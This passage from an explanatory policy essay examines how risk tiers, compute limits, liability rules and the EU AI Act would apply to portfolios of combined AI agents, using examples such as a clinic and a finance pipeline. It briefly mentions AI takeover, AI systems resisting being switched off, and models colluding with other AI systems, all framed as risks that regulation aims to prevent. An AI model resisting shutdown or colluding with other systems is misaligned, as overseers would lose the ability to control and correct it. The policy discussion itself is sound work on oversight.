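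A shared model makes faults easier to repair. In Drexler's example, self-driving cars pool their experience, so once one car meets a new problem, developers can test a correction and then release it to all of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that some protections, such as preventing a model from reproducing private training data, are more reliable if the model's maker builds them in than if every developer adds their own. A company that uses one model for everything may therefore have fewer faults, but each one can affect all of its systems. Keeping a second model for the most important checks is probably worth the extra cost.

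### Who answers for the result

In the finance example, one agent reports revenue in thousands and the next expects millions. If an investor loses money on the report, the loss comes from the combination of agents, which no one sold as a product. The maker of each agent can show that its product worked as described, the company that joined them can say it relied on both descriptions, and the maker of the underlying model had nothing to do with the units.

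*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of existing laws in which researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center identify this spreading of accountability as the leading under-regulated risk of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in company law, where a firm is liable as one body and an injured customer doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault. That solution is easy to apply to a portfolio with one owner, but much harder to apply to a loose network whose agents may have dealt with one another only once. Better logs would show what each agent did, but a court would still have to decide how much each action contributed to the harm.

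### Rules that permit tools and restrict general agents

Some people want the law to allow most AI but not general agents. MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that controllable AGI has proved harder to build than many researchers expected, and that building AGI without solving the control problem would by default lead to an AI takeover. He wants "tool AI" instead. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* makes a similar case.

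In these proposals, "tool AI" means AI that people can control, which is not necessarily specialised AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assigns each system a risk tier from 0 to 3, according to how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence, which here means skill at its tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in tier 1 because it is highly skilled but neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3 is in tier 2 because it is skilled and general. A robotaxi that drives as well as an expert should also be in tier 2, because it is skilled and autonomous.

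The requirements get stricter with each tier. Tier 1 systems need safety audits. For tier 2, the company must quantify the risk of major harm and get the authorities to approve it. Tier 3 systems, which have all three properties, need a mathematical proof that people can control them, including that they will never resist being switched off. Tier 4 systems, which use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use, would be prohibited until countries agree otherwise.

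A portfolio's tier depends on whether its parts are counted as separate systems or as one. In the clinic example, the property and licensing systems might each be in tier 1 or 2. A general orchestrator would be in tier 2 if people approved its steps and tier 3 if they didn't. The portfolio as a whole is skilled and general, so its tier also depends on its autonomy. Aguirre welcomes composite systems, provided that people stay closely involved, but defines strong autonomy to include any system that someone could "easily" make autonomous. If a company can turn off human approval in the settings, its portfolio would seem to belong in tier 3 even while approval is on.

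That reading closes an obvious loophole but is hard to apply, because both proposals require approval before training for tier 3, and a portfolio has no training run of its own. A company could assemble one in an afternoon from parts each approved for a lower tier. A rule for portfolios would need to apply when someone connects the parts or widens their permissions.

Aguirre's limit on computing power deals with portfolios more directly, because it counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every model involved. If a plan for the clinic draws on ten separately trained models that each took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the total is twice the limit of 10²⁷, though each model used only a fifth of it. If 1,000 specialists are instead adapted from one model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with another 10²³ for each adaptation, the shared training should count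 only once, so the total is 6 × 10²⁶ and the portfolio is legal. The limit would therefore encourage companies to build everything on one model, which makes shared faults more likely.

Aguirre also proposes strict liability for systems that have all three properties, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Any party responsible for the system could be made to pay the full damages and would have to settle shares with the others afterwards. This addresses spread-out accountability well, but developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for an exemption. In a company's portfolio, the specialists' makers might all be exempt, leaving the company that combined them to pay, which seems reasonable. In a patchwork with no central owner, every participant might qualify for the exemption. Regulators could reduce this gap by refusing the exemption for specialists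 designed to take orders from unknown agents.

Counting properties also misses some dangerous specialised systems. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, so the scheme needs exceptions based on subject.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggests a more technical way to keep tools under control. Neural networks would discover how to do something, then AI would turn that knowledge into ordinary code with a proof that the code meets a written specification. Only the code would go into use. In results Tegmark presented in November 2025, AI succeeded on 82% of such tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

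Checking systems against a specification could suit specialised systems very well, because a bounded task is easier to specify. The hard part is connecting them. Code that extracts revenue in thousands and code that analyses revenue in millions can each meet their specification but produce wrong results together. Someone would also have to specify the orchestrator, and it's hard to see how to write down in advance what a good response to "open a clinic" would be.

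### How the EU AI Act treats a portfolio

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from the systems that contain them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent is a system, so an agent built on another company's general-purpose model falls under two sets of rules. The model's maker has one set of duties, and the agent's provider may have another.

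The duties for general-purpose AI apply to models, not to systems. A model counts as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines list two indicators of this, which are training with at least 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Models built for one defined job, such as weather modelling, are likely to be excluded. General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP face further duties because of "systemic risk". Nannini and colleagues note that even one of the most advanced models could in principle be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

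These tests assess each model separately. If 1,000 narrow models were each trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP, their combined training compute would be five times the threshold for systemic risk, and together they might cover much of an economy. But probably none of them would be a general-purpose model, in which case these duties would apply to nobody.

Today's portfolios usually contain a general-purpose model, often as the orchestrator, and some of its maker's duties extend beyond the model itself. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, makers of systemic-risk models have to test them with tools and surrounding software, and consider whether they might collude or fail to coordinate with other AI systems. These requirements come closer than any other part of the EU's rules to addressing the dangers of combining many specialised systems. But the maker can't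 foresee every combination that its customers will build.

The rules for systems depend mainly on what they are used for. In the clinic's portfolio, the hiring system would be high-risk because it screens job applicants, while the systems for property and equipment probably wouldn't be. The most closely regulated part could therefore be one of the narrowest. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its documents and contracts. A general orchestrator sold for any purpose would face strict rules even if nobody had used it for a high-risk purpose.

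It is less clear whether a portfolio is one system or many. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for set-ups that combine several agents, but that the relation between this term and "AI agents" is still evolving. A 2026 amendment helps when a company puts a system to a new, high-risk purpose. That company takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider generally has to help with documents and technical access. In the clinic's case, though, every system might keep its original purpose, and the danger might come only from joining them.

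The table compares how the main rules would probably apply to a portfolio with a general orchestrator.

| Rule | Narrow specialist | General orchestrator | Whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Tier 1, or tier 2 if it also acts alone | Tier 2 or 3 | Tier 3 if people could easily be left out |
| Aguirre's compute limit | Counts its own training | Counts its own training | Counts every model behind a result |
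| EU duties for general-purpose models | Usually none | Fall on the model's maker | None for the combination |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Depend on its use | Likely unless the provider excludes such uses | Unclear, because the Act may see one system or many |

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift toward the orchestration layer, where interactions between agents create new risks. This makes sense for a company's portfolio, since whoever runs that layer chooses the parts, grants the permissions and can see the logs. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full list of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, instead of debating its architecture. A company that adds systems to its portfolio every week would have to keep updating that list, and regulators would need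 to decide how much change calls for a new assessment.

Neither approach does much about a patchwork of agents that nobody owns as a whole, because no provider exists to make the list. In that case, the law can act only on the owners of the separate agents, for example by requiring them to register their agents, keep logs and carry insurance before trading with strangers.
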